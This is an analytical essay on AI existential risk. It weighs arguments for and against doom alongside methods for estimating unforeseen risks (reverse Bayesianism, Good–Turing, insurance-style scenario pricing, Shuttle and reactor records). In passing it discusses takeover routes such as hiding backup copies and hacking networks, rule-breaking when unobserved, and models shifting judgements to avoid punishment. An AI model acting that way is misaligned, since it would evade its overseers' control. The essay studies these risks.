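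An AI system's preferences could be both impossible to predict and almost certain to be fatal to us. If only a tiny share of possible preferences leave room for people, we can expect a bad result without knowing which preferences will emerge, just as we can expect a lottery ticket to lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn. But training is not a random draw. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, segyges objects that similar reasoning would rule out autocorrect. Almost all of the nearly 12 million possible five-letter strings are the wrong correction for a given typing error, yet phones often pick the right one because their makers fitted the software to what people write.

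The ice cream example partly answers this. Autocorrect handles much the same kind of text year after year, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what a system will do in situations unlike its training. Quirk was unsure that an AI system would be creative enough to invent new options for itself. That doubt is harder to maintain now. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis. But inventing a proof doesn't show that a system's preferences will change when it has new options.

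The most detailed criticism of the premise is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize. They argue that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training. Natural selection could shape human motives only through the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life. Training directly adjusts every connection in an AI system, which they consider closer to how a brain learns. They say you can reliably predict that someone raised in a culture where everyone thinks it is immoral to lend money at interest will think so too.

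This is a good reason to expect training to have more control over motives than evolution did, but the lending example is less reassuring than it seems. In medieval Europe, where the Church condemned usury, merchants devised contracts that earned much the same return as loans without being called loans. Learning the rule did not determine what they would do once they found a way around it.

Barnett and colleagues also dispute the book's evidence for "alien drives" in AI systems, which includes the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They reply that antisemitism is all too human and that such behaviour is rare. The first point weakens the claim that AI motives are alien but is little reassurance, since a superintelligence with the motives of some humans could also be catastrophic. A reader's comment on the essay similarly argues that even a superintelligent human would be dangerous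 to people with different preferences. The rarity of the behaviour is better evidence against the book, provided the behaviour stays rare as systems become more powerful.

Sympathetic readers also disagree with the book's certainty. In his *Book Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts its thesis but would put "probably" before "dies". That change matters because someone who thinks extinction is 70% likely is less sure of it than we are that ice will melt.

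### What greater ability can achieve

The chess example also assumes that the stronger player has enough pieces to win. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that one species has driven another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. They find that AI cannot currently do any of these to us on its own. They also observe that less intelligent species have wiped out more intelligent ones. Plants, for example, probably contributed to a mass extinction by changing the atmosphere.

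Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this search for routes to miss the important ones. They compare us to the Aztecs facing guns. In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer explains that believers rely on such analogies because a human cannot give a direct example of an option no human could have thought of. Swoboda and colleagues list some options we can imagine, such as making money on financial markets, hacking military networks and hiding backup copies. They infer these abilities largely from defining superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything. Inferring them from a definition leaves unanswered Pinker's objection that even a very clever system would need to run experiments.

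Some things are also unpredictable for everyone. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disc. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom has become as large as the discs, so nobody, however intelligent, could predict the path further. A good player can still keep the ball in play by reacting to where it goes. A system that could react quickly and often would therefore depend less on a perfect plan than one with a single chance to attack.

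### Powerful systems that nobody understands

People can also expect harm from AI without supposing that it wants anything. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set out this version in four steps:

- Until now, people have developed technology largely by understanding how it works.
- Developers make AI systems by repeatedly modifying random systems until they behave as desired, so they do not understand the mechanisms inside.
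- Systems that people do not understand are more likely to have undesired effects.
- If the systems are powerful, those effects may be catastrophic.

The second step is fairly uncontroversial. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who calls himself a technology optimist, likewise describes AI as closer to something grown than something made.

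Grace and colleagues raise drug development as a counterexample to the first step, because it involves a lot of trial and error. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody explained how it relieves pain until 1971. Doctors could use it because they had seen its effects in many patients. Ignorance could still be dangerous. Thalidomide, a sedative sold from the late 1950s, harmed thousands of babies before companies withdrew it. But a dose harms only the person who takes it or an unborn child, whereas one AI agent can change many organisations' systems at once. A tablet also stays the same from year to year, while developers often replace the model behind an agent, so earlier trials may not apply.

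The argument's larger gap is in its last step. Grace and colleagues note that it gives a reason to expect unusually high risks from the technology but doesn't establish how large they are. Suppose agents take N actions a year, a share p of those actions do serious damage, and a share q of the damaging ones grow into a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes a year is then N × p × q. If N is a trillion, p is one in a million and q is one in a billion, we should expect one catastrophe every thousand years. If q is one in a million instead, we should expect one every year. Not understanding the agents is a reason to think p is high, but the danger also depends on q, which depends mostly on how tightly hospitals, power grids and other systems are connected and what stops a failure from spreading.

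This version does not require superintelligence, and some prominent sceptics accept part of it. Richards and colleagues think AI accidents could kill millions, for example if governments built AI into autonomous nuclear weapons. They think a flawed, less intelligent system is more likely to cause such an accident.

### How to test such predictions

Barnett and colleagues call the theory in the book "functionally unfalsifiable". They want it to make testable predictions about systems that precede superintelligence, and do not ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof. The investor Marc Andreessen has also demanded a testable hypothesis. A common reply is that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the middle, just as scientists can forecast the climate in 2100 but not the weather in two months. A commenter under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* answered that climate forecasts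 for 2100 almost always come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070.

The standard examples of predicting an outcome without the path to it also offer predictions that can be tested before the outcome. As an ice cube melts in water, for instance, the cube shrinks and the water cools. A claim that offers no such predictions can still be true, and the claim that superintelligence will be safe is also hard to test in advance. But the lack of early tests limits how confident anyone should be.

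Capability is the easiest part to check, and here the believers have done well. Williams reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It happened that July. Like Kokotajlo's record, this tells us little about what such systems will aim at. On that question, the following observations would be more useful:

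- **Preferences:** If developers can regularly predict a new model's preferences in unfamiliar situations before they test it, the book is wrong to call those preferences practically impossible to predict. Repeated surprises would support it.
- **Rule-breaking:** If more capable systems break rules more often when they would gain by it and have no sign that anyone is watching, that supports the book. A steady fall towards zero would count against it.
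- **Repairs:** If a fault that developers have trained away returns when a system gets new tools or powers, the book's account of training looks better. If repairs usually carry over, the case for improving safety step by step does.

The reviewer in Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, who had been critical of the book, became more receptive after an experiment in which AI models judged pieces of work. The models gave positive judgements about 74% of the time, but only 3% when told that positive judgements would lead to "punishment". The reviewer took this as a sign that the models act on the consequences they anticipate. But a system that had only learned to imitate people might do the same, so the result is only weak support for the book.

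Friendly behaviour by AI systems is also ambiguous evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares discount it because developers trained the systems to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could just as well suspect a co-worker who brings in cookies of planning to poison the office. But we have long experience of co-workers, including many who could have harmed us and did not, and no experience of AI systems powerful enough to defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares think this lack of experience is the central difficulty, because engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to succeed if they rebelled.

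Barnett and colleagues expect a long period when AI systems, like Microsoft today, can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world. If they are right, how those systems use their limited power will be much better evidence than how a chatbot behaves in conversation. If AI systems instead suddenly gain the ability to take over, there may be little time to collect that evidence.

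The version about accidents is easier to test, because it predicts that the worst failures will grow as agents gain wider access. If many more agents get administrator rights and their worst mistakes still stay within one organisation, that is evidence that q is small. If one agent's mistake brings down several hospitals whose managers thought they were independent, q is probably larger than the managers believed.

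## How to reason about possibilities nobody has listed

Suppose an engineer lists the ways a hospital's computers could go down: a power failure (50%), a cyberattack (30%) and a hardware fault (20%). These add up to 100%, so the engineer has given every other cause a probability of zero, perhaps without meaning to. The standard way to respond to evidence E is to replace the probability of a hypothesis H with P(H and E) / P(E). If P(H) is zero, P(H and E) is also zero, so no evidence can raise the probability of H. Even if the engineer found strong signs that an AI agent had deleted the hospital's login credentials, the formula would still give zero probability to the agent having caused the outage.

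The engineer can't avoid this by giving the agent a small probability in advance, because the idea has not occurred to them. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) point out that economists who write about uncertainty mostly discuss possibilities that people can imagine, and tend to neglect unknown unknowns, about which people can't make probability judgements.

### Adding "something else" to the list

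The engineer can still add a catch-all, "something not on this list", and give it 10%. The other causes then fall to 45%, 27% and 18%. If the engineer later thinks of the agent, they can move 4% to it from the catch-all and leave 6% for whatever is still missing.

People tend to give the catch-all too little probability, as they did in the fault-tree experiment. That probability is also hard to revise. If the corridor lights are still on, a power failure becomes less likely, because it would probably have put them out. But without knowing what "something else" is, the engineer can't say how likely it is to leave the lights on. When the evidence fits every listed cause badly, it makes sense to raise the probability of the catch-all, but there is no formula for how much.

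In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) doubt that a catch-all for every other way the world might be makes sense. To define it, a person would need some grasp of all the possibilities before subtracting the familiar ones. They more readily accept a modest catch-all, which covers whatever a person suspects they have left out of a particular decision. "Some other way for an agent with administrator rights to cut off several hospitals" is an example of the modest kind, while "something terrible involving AI" is much closer to the kind they doubt.

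### When a new possibility appears

Many people have no catch-all in mind when a new possibility occurs to them, so they need another way to make room for it. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed the best-known rule in *Reverse Bayesianism*. A person should take probability from the old possibilities in proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same:

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B).

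Suppose the engineer first gave the three old causes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and now gives the agent 10%. The old causes fall to 45%, 27% and 18%, so a cyberattack (27%) is still one and a half times as likely as a hardware fault (18%). This is the reverse of ordinary updating, in which evidence rules out a possibility and the remaining ones share its probability in proportion to their own.

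The rule gives no guidance on how much probability a newly discovered possibility should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian reasoning has the same gap, since it doesn't supply anyone's starting probabilities either. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help in the dispute about AI, because two people who have just heard of a new danger can give it probabilities of 0.01% and 10% and both be following the rule.

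Thinking of a new possibility should sometimes also change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose an outage happened at 3 a.m., when no staff were on duty, and an investigator thinks sabotage is four times as likely as an accident. She then remembers that AI agents do the maintenance at night. An accident should now seem much more likely relative to sabotage, although both were on her original list. Steele and Stefánsson use counterexamples to argue that reverse Bayesianism, which keeps those relative probabilities fixed, can't be a general requirement of rationality.

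*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) offers a way to save the rule by splitting the change into two steps. A person first assigns some probability to the new possibility, keeping the ratios between the old probabilities, and then updates on any ordinary evidence that came with it. This works well when news prompts the idea, such as a report that another hospital's agent has failed. It is less convincing for the investigator, who only remembered something she already knew.

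For someone worried about AI, what to believe before the new possibility appears may matter more. Steele and Stefánsson accept that people can't predict what they will become aware of, but think people can often tell when they are likely to be missing something. One of their examples is a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Even its supporters admit that science can't yet predict all the effects of doing this worldwide.

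They argue that people should take this expectation into account now, using a principle they call awareness reflection. A person's present credences should roughly match the average of the credences she expects to have after becoming aware of more possibilities. Suppose a hospital manager puts the chance of a disastrous outage at 2%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that a thorough review would uncover a new danger and raise her estimate to 9%, and a 70% chance that it would leave the estimate unchanged. Her credence should already be 0.3 × 9% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.1%. She still needs some basis for the 30% and the 9%.

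### Counting past surprises

The record of earlier surprises is one possible basis. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a simple estimate during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. The chance that the next observation will be of a new type is about

(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

If a hospital group has recorded 100 incidents involving AI agents, and 12 of them are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 12%.

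To see why, imagine shuffling the 100 incidents into a random order. The last one is a surprise only if no earlier incident was of the same type, so it must be one of the 12 one-off incidents. There is a 12% chance that one of those comes last, and the 101st incident should be about as likely to be a surprise as the 100th. With so few one-off incidents, the true figure could easily be several percentage points higher or lower.

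The estimate also depends on how broadly the types are defined. If the hospital group classifies incidents by the exact command the agent ran, nearly every incident may count as a new type. If its only types are "lost data" and "leaked data", even an incident with surprising details can fit a familiar type. There may then be no one-off incidents, in which case the estimate falls to zero.

An incident can also be new without being severe, and all 12 of the one-off incidents might have been trivial. To get from a 12% chance of a new type of incident to the risk of a catastrophe, we would need to know what share of new types are catastrophic. A record that contains no catastrophes is little help in estimating that share.

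The estimate also assumes that the next incident will arise under the same conditions as earlier ones. An agent that could only edit documents last year but controls the backup systems this year can fail in ways that no earlier agent could. This seriously limits the estimate's usefulness for AI, because people who fear an unforeseen catastrophe mostly expect it from systems with more power than today's.

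Different assumptions can also produce very different estimates from one record. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies how someone could form beliefs about novelty without naming any new thing. In one of the rules Schipper analyses, the chance that the next observation is new is

(αk + θ) / (T + θ),

where T is the number of observations and k is the number of types so far. A higher θ means that the person expected more novelty at the outset, and a higher α means that each past surprise makes them expect more surprises. Suppose the 100 incidents fall into 30 types. With α = 0 and θ = 1, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan in 1838, the chance is 1/101, or about 1%. With α = 0.4 and θ = 1, it is 13/101, or about 13%.

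Neither person has made a mistake. Schipper treats α and θ as part of a person's beliefs, which we could infer from the bets they accept. Schipper thinks this suits a subject like human invention, where history offers limited data. The rule also assumes that the order of observations doesn't matter, which is reasonable only if each one arises in a similar way.

### Does ignorance count for or against the danger?

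The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people should stop trying to forecast the longer-term effects of AI. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argues that nobody can foresee them, just as nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea what those would bring. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which means considering every specific scenario unlikely, including the one where AI destroys us. He also warns that destroying is easier than creating, so destruction is easier to describe, and people who keep arguing about the future talk themselves into pessimism.

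Cowen concludes that we should "take the plunge". Scott Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, describes the mistake he sees in this as "we have no idea what will happen, therefore it will be fine." If astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth, we would have no idea what its crew wanted, but few people would find that reassuring.

The number of possible outcomes doesn't determine how likely any one of them is, because outcomes differ in how specific and how probable they are. Alexander considers the possibility that Cowen is counting outcomes. On that reasoning, if the starship's arrival could end in a hundred ways and the aliens kill us in only one, the risk is 1%. Someone could then lower the estimate just by inventing more harmless endings, such as Alexander's example of a religion that requires the aliens to give gingerbread cookies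 to one civilization every 555 galactic years.

He also rejects the idea that a danger has no probability until someone proves it. He says that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors reassured people that there was no evidence the virus could spread between humans, even though nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander's rule that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability is also questionable. "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes very little" can't all have a 50% chance. His example of total uncertainty is a sentence made of nonsense words, and we know more about AI than we do about that sentence. His own 33% estimate for human extinction from AI did not come from this rule, and he agrees that things may well turn out fine.

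Cowen's position is stronger than the fallacy Alexander attacks. Radical uncertainty does count against any one specific prediction, but "AI kills everyone somehow" covers many possible scenarios. Suppose the future divides into 200 equally detailed scenarios with a 0.5% chance each. If humanity dies out in two of them, the risk is 1%, and if it dies out in sixty, the risk is 30%. Every scenario is a distant possibility in both cases, so knowing that each one is unlikely doesn't tell us the total risk.

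His remark about destruction can also support either side. If destruction is only easier to describe than creation, we should distrust our pessimism. But if it is easier to destroy than to create, we have a reason to expect more harm than good from a powerful system whose effects nobody can control.

Cowen's better argument is that the alternatives to AI are uncertain too. He thinks the relatively safe and stable period most Americans have lived through is ending anyway, so carrying on as before is not an option. AI might help with other existential risks, and he expects that if America waited, it would face a Chinese version of the same problem. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), a note on an interview, he also objects that people worried about AI are too willing to give up freedom and empower the state to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

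Precautions can have dangers that nobody has listed. Karni and Vierø describe how, during France's attempt to build the Panama Canal, French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water, but nobody yet knew that mosquitoes spread the disease. New technologies can also have unlisted benefits. Steele and Stefánsson recount that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who chose hydropower over coal did not know that it would warm the climate less, which was one of the best reasons to choose it.

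Someone who counts the unlisted dangers of AI must also count its unlisted benefits and the unlisted dangers of stopping it. These don't necessarily cancel out. Karni and Vierø (2014) model a person who holds a belief about how likely they are to discover unknown consequences and also attaches a value to consequences they can't describe. Ignorance alone doesn't make that value positive, negative or zero, so people need some known fact to justify leaning one way. Cowen can point to fire and the printing press, which did great harm but which we wouldn't want to give up. Someone who believes in catastrophic AI risk can reply that people who postpone a technology can usually adopt it later, but humanity can't recover from extinction.

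Alexander is therefore right that "nobody can foresee this" is no evidence of safety, but someone who believes in catastrophic risk still needs a reason to expect the unforeseen effects to be that bad.

### Could the unknown risks be the largest?

The writer Michael Dickens offers one such reason for unknown risks in general, based on a pattern in known risks. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in a million from an asteroid or comet, one in 10,000 from a supervolcano, one in 1,000 from nuclear war, one in 30 from an engineered pandemic and one in 10 from AI that does not share human values. The most recently discovered risks tend to be the largest. If the trend continues, the worst risks may be ones nobody has discovered yet.

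Ord notes that scientists in 1930 would have missed most of the dangers on his list. They would not have included nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered fission until 1938.

Dickens is no more than 50% confident in the argument and discusses several objections:

- Newer risks may only look larger because we know less about them. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of asteroids and volcanoes, which is good evidence that these rarely kill everyone. We have no comparable record for engineered pandemics or advanced AI, so our estimates for them may simply be too high.
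- People may already have found all the important kinds of risk, and be ignorant only of the details. Dickens tried to write a complete list of kinds to check this, but gave up after about a dozen.
- Future generations may take more care. Ord gives this as the main reason his estimate for unforeseen risks is not higher.
- Superintelligent AI may matter more than anything still undiscovered, because it could take control of the future away from humans. Dickens finds this the most persuasive objection.

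The objection about newer risks seems especially damaging because the trend consists of one philosopher's estimates rather than observed catastrophes. Estimates of unknown risks also differ widely. Ord puts unforeseen risks from human activity at one in 30. In a 2015 report, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put "unknown consequences" at only one in 1,000, still twenty times their figure for nuclear war.

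Most of Dickens's examples are whole technologies that nobody had thought of, so they provide little direct support for a claim about AI, which is already a recognized risk. Nuclear winter is a closer comparison. Soon after 1945, people worried that nuclear weapons might end humanity, but scientists did not describe how smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the planet until the early 1980s. Ord thinks the earlier worry was reasonable even though nobody had found the right mechanism. But people in 1945 had already seen a single bomb destroy a city, and finding a mechanism did not make extinction likely, since Ord still puts the risk from nuclear war at only one in 1,000.

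### Writing catastrophes down and pricing them

One response to unlisted possibilities is to pay people to list more of them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose doing this for AI in *Dark Speculation*, with insurance underwriters pricing each result. They want to counter what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

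Insurers in the United States already do something similar for terrorism. A federal programme has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium across Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. No such attack has happened anywhere, but these details let insurers work out which customers it would affect.

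Carpenter and colleagues would repeat the following steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the figures into an overall estimate and publishes it with the story.
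5. The agency writes a new story.

In their model, catastrophes of each kind arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and cause an average loss of ξ. The expected annual loss from each kind is λ × ξ, and the agency adds up these losses for all the kinds that people have observed or imagined. Suppose the underwriters think that the deleted hospital credentials would lead to disaster once in 500 years, at a cost of $50 billion. That adds $100 million to the expected annual loss. An analyst who does no organised speculation might have only a 30% chance of noticing a danger like this, and so would miss $70 million of that loss on average.

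This result depends on the underwriters' figures being right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the estimated losses but acknowledge that the estimates can't be checked without a real catastrophe. A consistent bias could be serious because each new story can only add to the total. If underwriters are reluctant to give any story a rate below one in 10,000 a year, 500 far-fetched stories that don't overlap will add up to a 5% annual risk.

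Keeping the writers and underwriters apart should help. A writer's job is to invent something new and describe it vividly, and underwriters who did not write the story can more easily call it nearly impossible. But the underwriters may be as alarmed as the writers, and Carpenter and colleagues show that a single exaggerated estimate could push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay a system. This is more likely in the early rounds, when few other estimates balance it.

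The stories may be more useful than the prices. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include a point at which someone could have prevented the disaster. An underwriter who examined the hospital story would have to ask whether the backups had ever run without the deleted credentials, and the hospitals could test that however likely the disaster is. But publishing the stories could give attackers ideas. A hostile AI system might avoid the plans people had prepared for and choose one they had not imagined, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some speculation private.

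The estimate leaves out catastrophes that nobody has imagined yet, and people who have estimated the probability of hundreds of others may become overconfident that little is missing. Comparing lists from several teams would be a partial check. If each team keeps producing kinds of catastrophe that no other team has thought of, the combined list is probably far from complete. Heavy overlap could mean that the list is nearly complete or that the teams all have the same blind spots.

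## What the failure record of earlier technologies can show

Underwriters who price an imagined AI catastrophe need to start from a record of real losses, and their choice of record can change the price more than any detail of the scenario. This is the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, each with its own base rate.

### Which past cases are comparable

Autonomous AI systems have something in common with the members of at least five classes:

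- Software fails all the time but has rarely killed many people at once. One of the worst cases is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.
- Nuclear reactors have had roughly one accident that damaged the core for every few thousand years of operation.
- Drugs sometimes prove dangerous after approval. Karen Lasser and colleagues reported in 2002 that of 548 new drugs that American regulators approved between 1975 and 1999, 16 (about 3%) had left the market for safety reasons.
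- General-purpose technologies, such as writing and electricity, transform whole economies. In 2005 the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of them. Some have done great harm, but none has ended humanity.
- More capable species can displace others. As modern humans spread, all other human species disappeared. North America lost about 70% of its genera of large mammals around the time people arrived, though a changing climate may share the blame.

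An AI catastrophe with mass deaths looks very unlikely if we judge by the record of software, but even extinction is a serious possibility if we judge by the arrival of modern humans. A sceptic can argue that people design, sell and switch off AI systems, which nobody did with early humans. A believer can reply that AI systems can make plans, unlike earlier technologies such as the steam engine.

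Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, distinguish two errors in predicting a new product's reliability from the record of older products. The sample of older products may misrepresent their class, or the new product may not belong to that class, and more data reduces only the first error. They ask whether software that lands an aircraft is similar to software that controls it throughout the flight, and observe that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity.

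One response is to average over the classes. Someone who gives 90% of the weight to classes that suggest a 0.1% risk, and 10% to a class that suggests 50%, gets about 5%. If they cut the 10% weight to 0.1%, the risk falls to about 0.15%. The result depends almost entirely on how much weight they give the comparison with a more capable species, and another decade of records about ordinary software would hardly change that weight.

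Even a large and relevant reference class helps little if the outcome lies far outside it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes the death tolls of 13,000 terrorist attacks, which follow a regular pattern, and extends the pattern to the whole human population. The result is a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists wipe out humanity in 50 years. titotal advises against trusting this estimate, because a very slight bend in the curve would make it a thousand times smaller. A similar record of deaths from AI would probably give a tiny risk too, but it would describe today's systems rather than the ones people fear. Some sceptics say that AI extinction has no reference class at all.

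### What a clean record rules out

If each use of a technology has the same independent chance p of failing, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is approximately 3/n, an approximation known as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths. After 100 such operations, the death rate could still be as high as about 3%. They give the rule for more than 30 cases because the approximation is less accurate below that.

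The bound is a pessimistic limit rather than a best estimate. Suppose a new operation has had no deaths in 30 patients, which gives a bound of 10%, and an older one has had 20 deaths in 1,000, a rate of 2%. A surgeon who prefers the older operation because 2% is less than 10% is comparing an average with a worst case. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this conservatism can backfire when people use the figures to make decisions, and recommends using all the available information instead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. If ten safeguards have each passed 30 tests, adding their bounds gives one expected failure each time all ten are used, although it is extremely unlikely that all ten are that bad.

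### The Space Shuttle

NASA's shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. (The nine successes that Casper and colleagues count were Challenger's own.) For 24 flights, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 12.5% on the loss rate, and the exact formula gives 11.7%. The fleet's record was therefore compatible with losing about one flight in nine.

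NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The 24 flights without a loss were weak evidence for choosing between these estimates. Such a record was almost certain if the managers were right, but it still had a 79% chance if the engineers were right. Someone who began with equal confidence in both estimates should then have been only 56% confident in the managers' estimate. After the loss on the 25th flight, that figure should have fallen to about 0.1%. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*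 gives the programme's final record as 133 successful missions and two losses, or one loss in 68. At the managers' rate, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was about one in a million.

The managers could have made a better estimate from the record of earlier rockets, which they already had. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials set the record aside because those rockets had carried no crew. The shuttle was different, as they said, but they had no evidence that the difference made it a thousand times safer.

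NASA officials also misread partial failures. On shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets. In one case the erosion was a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman replied that a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load has no safety factor, because the beam should not crack at all. The rings should not have eroded either, so these flights were evidence of danger even though their crews returned safely.

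Feynman also estimated the risk from faults that nobody had found yet. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half of that period and three in the second. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a flight took about 500 seconds, the chance was 1 in 500 per engine per flight. He could give the surprise a probability without describing it, but he had a record of serious failures in the same engines doing the same job. There is no comparable record for AI agents and mass deaths.

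NASA later recalculated the risks of the early shuttle flights using what it had learned over 30 years. According to a news report on collectSPACE, the chance of disaster had been 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen. At those odds, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 7%. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the two accidents, when engineers addressed its main causes. This is a reason to doubt that AI agents will become safer simply through uneventful use.

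### Why testing can't show that software is safe enough

Aviation authorities require some aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software for comparable reliability. A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once every 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

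Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian calculation. For someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Only someone who was already confident for other reasons could expect it to run for a billion hours without failing.

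Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because testers tend to find the frequent ones first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running. Such a fault would probably never appear in testing but would appear about 200 times a year across a million machines.

AI companies have far more running time to learn from than Butler and Finelli imagined. A million agents working round the clock for a year would log nearly 9 billion hours. If none of them caused a catastrophe, the rule of three would put the rate below one per 2.9 billion hours, which is better than the aviation standard. But the same agents would work another 9 billion hours the next year, so the bound would still allow three catastrophes that year. The calculation also treats every hour as an independent trial, but copies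 of one model share its faults and may meet the same unusual situation on the same day.

Littlewood and Strigini note that telephone switches in the American network reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. That day, one switch restarted and sent messages that triggered a bug in its neighbours, which restarted and did the same to theirs. The disruption lasted nine hours.

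In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say that cheap computing has made far longer simulated tests possible. The doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They say they never set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit varies with the system and the evidence. Engineers who fully understand a simple program can have more confidence in it than tests alone could provide. Such confidence is harder to reach for AI systems whose makers do not understand their inner workings, though a lack of confidence does not imply that a system is unsafe.

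### A reactor estimate and its later record

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem when they estimated the risk of an accident that had never happened. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, American officials in 1957 used a poll of experts to estimate the chance of the worst kind of accident at about one in a million per reactor per year. They conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

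The American nuclear regulator's *Reactor Safety Study* (NRC, 1975) was far more thorough. Commercial reactors of the type it covered had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, so by the rule of three the risk could still have been 1.5% per reactor per year. The team therefore listed the sequences of failures that could melt a core, estimated the probability of each, and added them up to get about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They estimated that their accident probabilities could be off by about a factor of five in either direction.

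*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, depending on whether Fukushima's three reactors count as one accident or three. The 1975 estimate implies between 0.5 and 0.75 accidents over that period, so the actual number was four to ten times as high. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 1975 study covered American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. Even so, the record is close to the top of the stated range.

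People disagreed about this at the time. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article named after the study's report number, added the experience of foreign and US Navy reactors and concluded that the study could not have underestimated the likelihood of a core melt. But nobody had yet looked inside the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had lost its cooling in 1979. Later inspections showed that about half of its core had melted.

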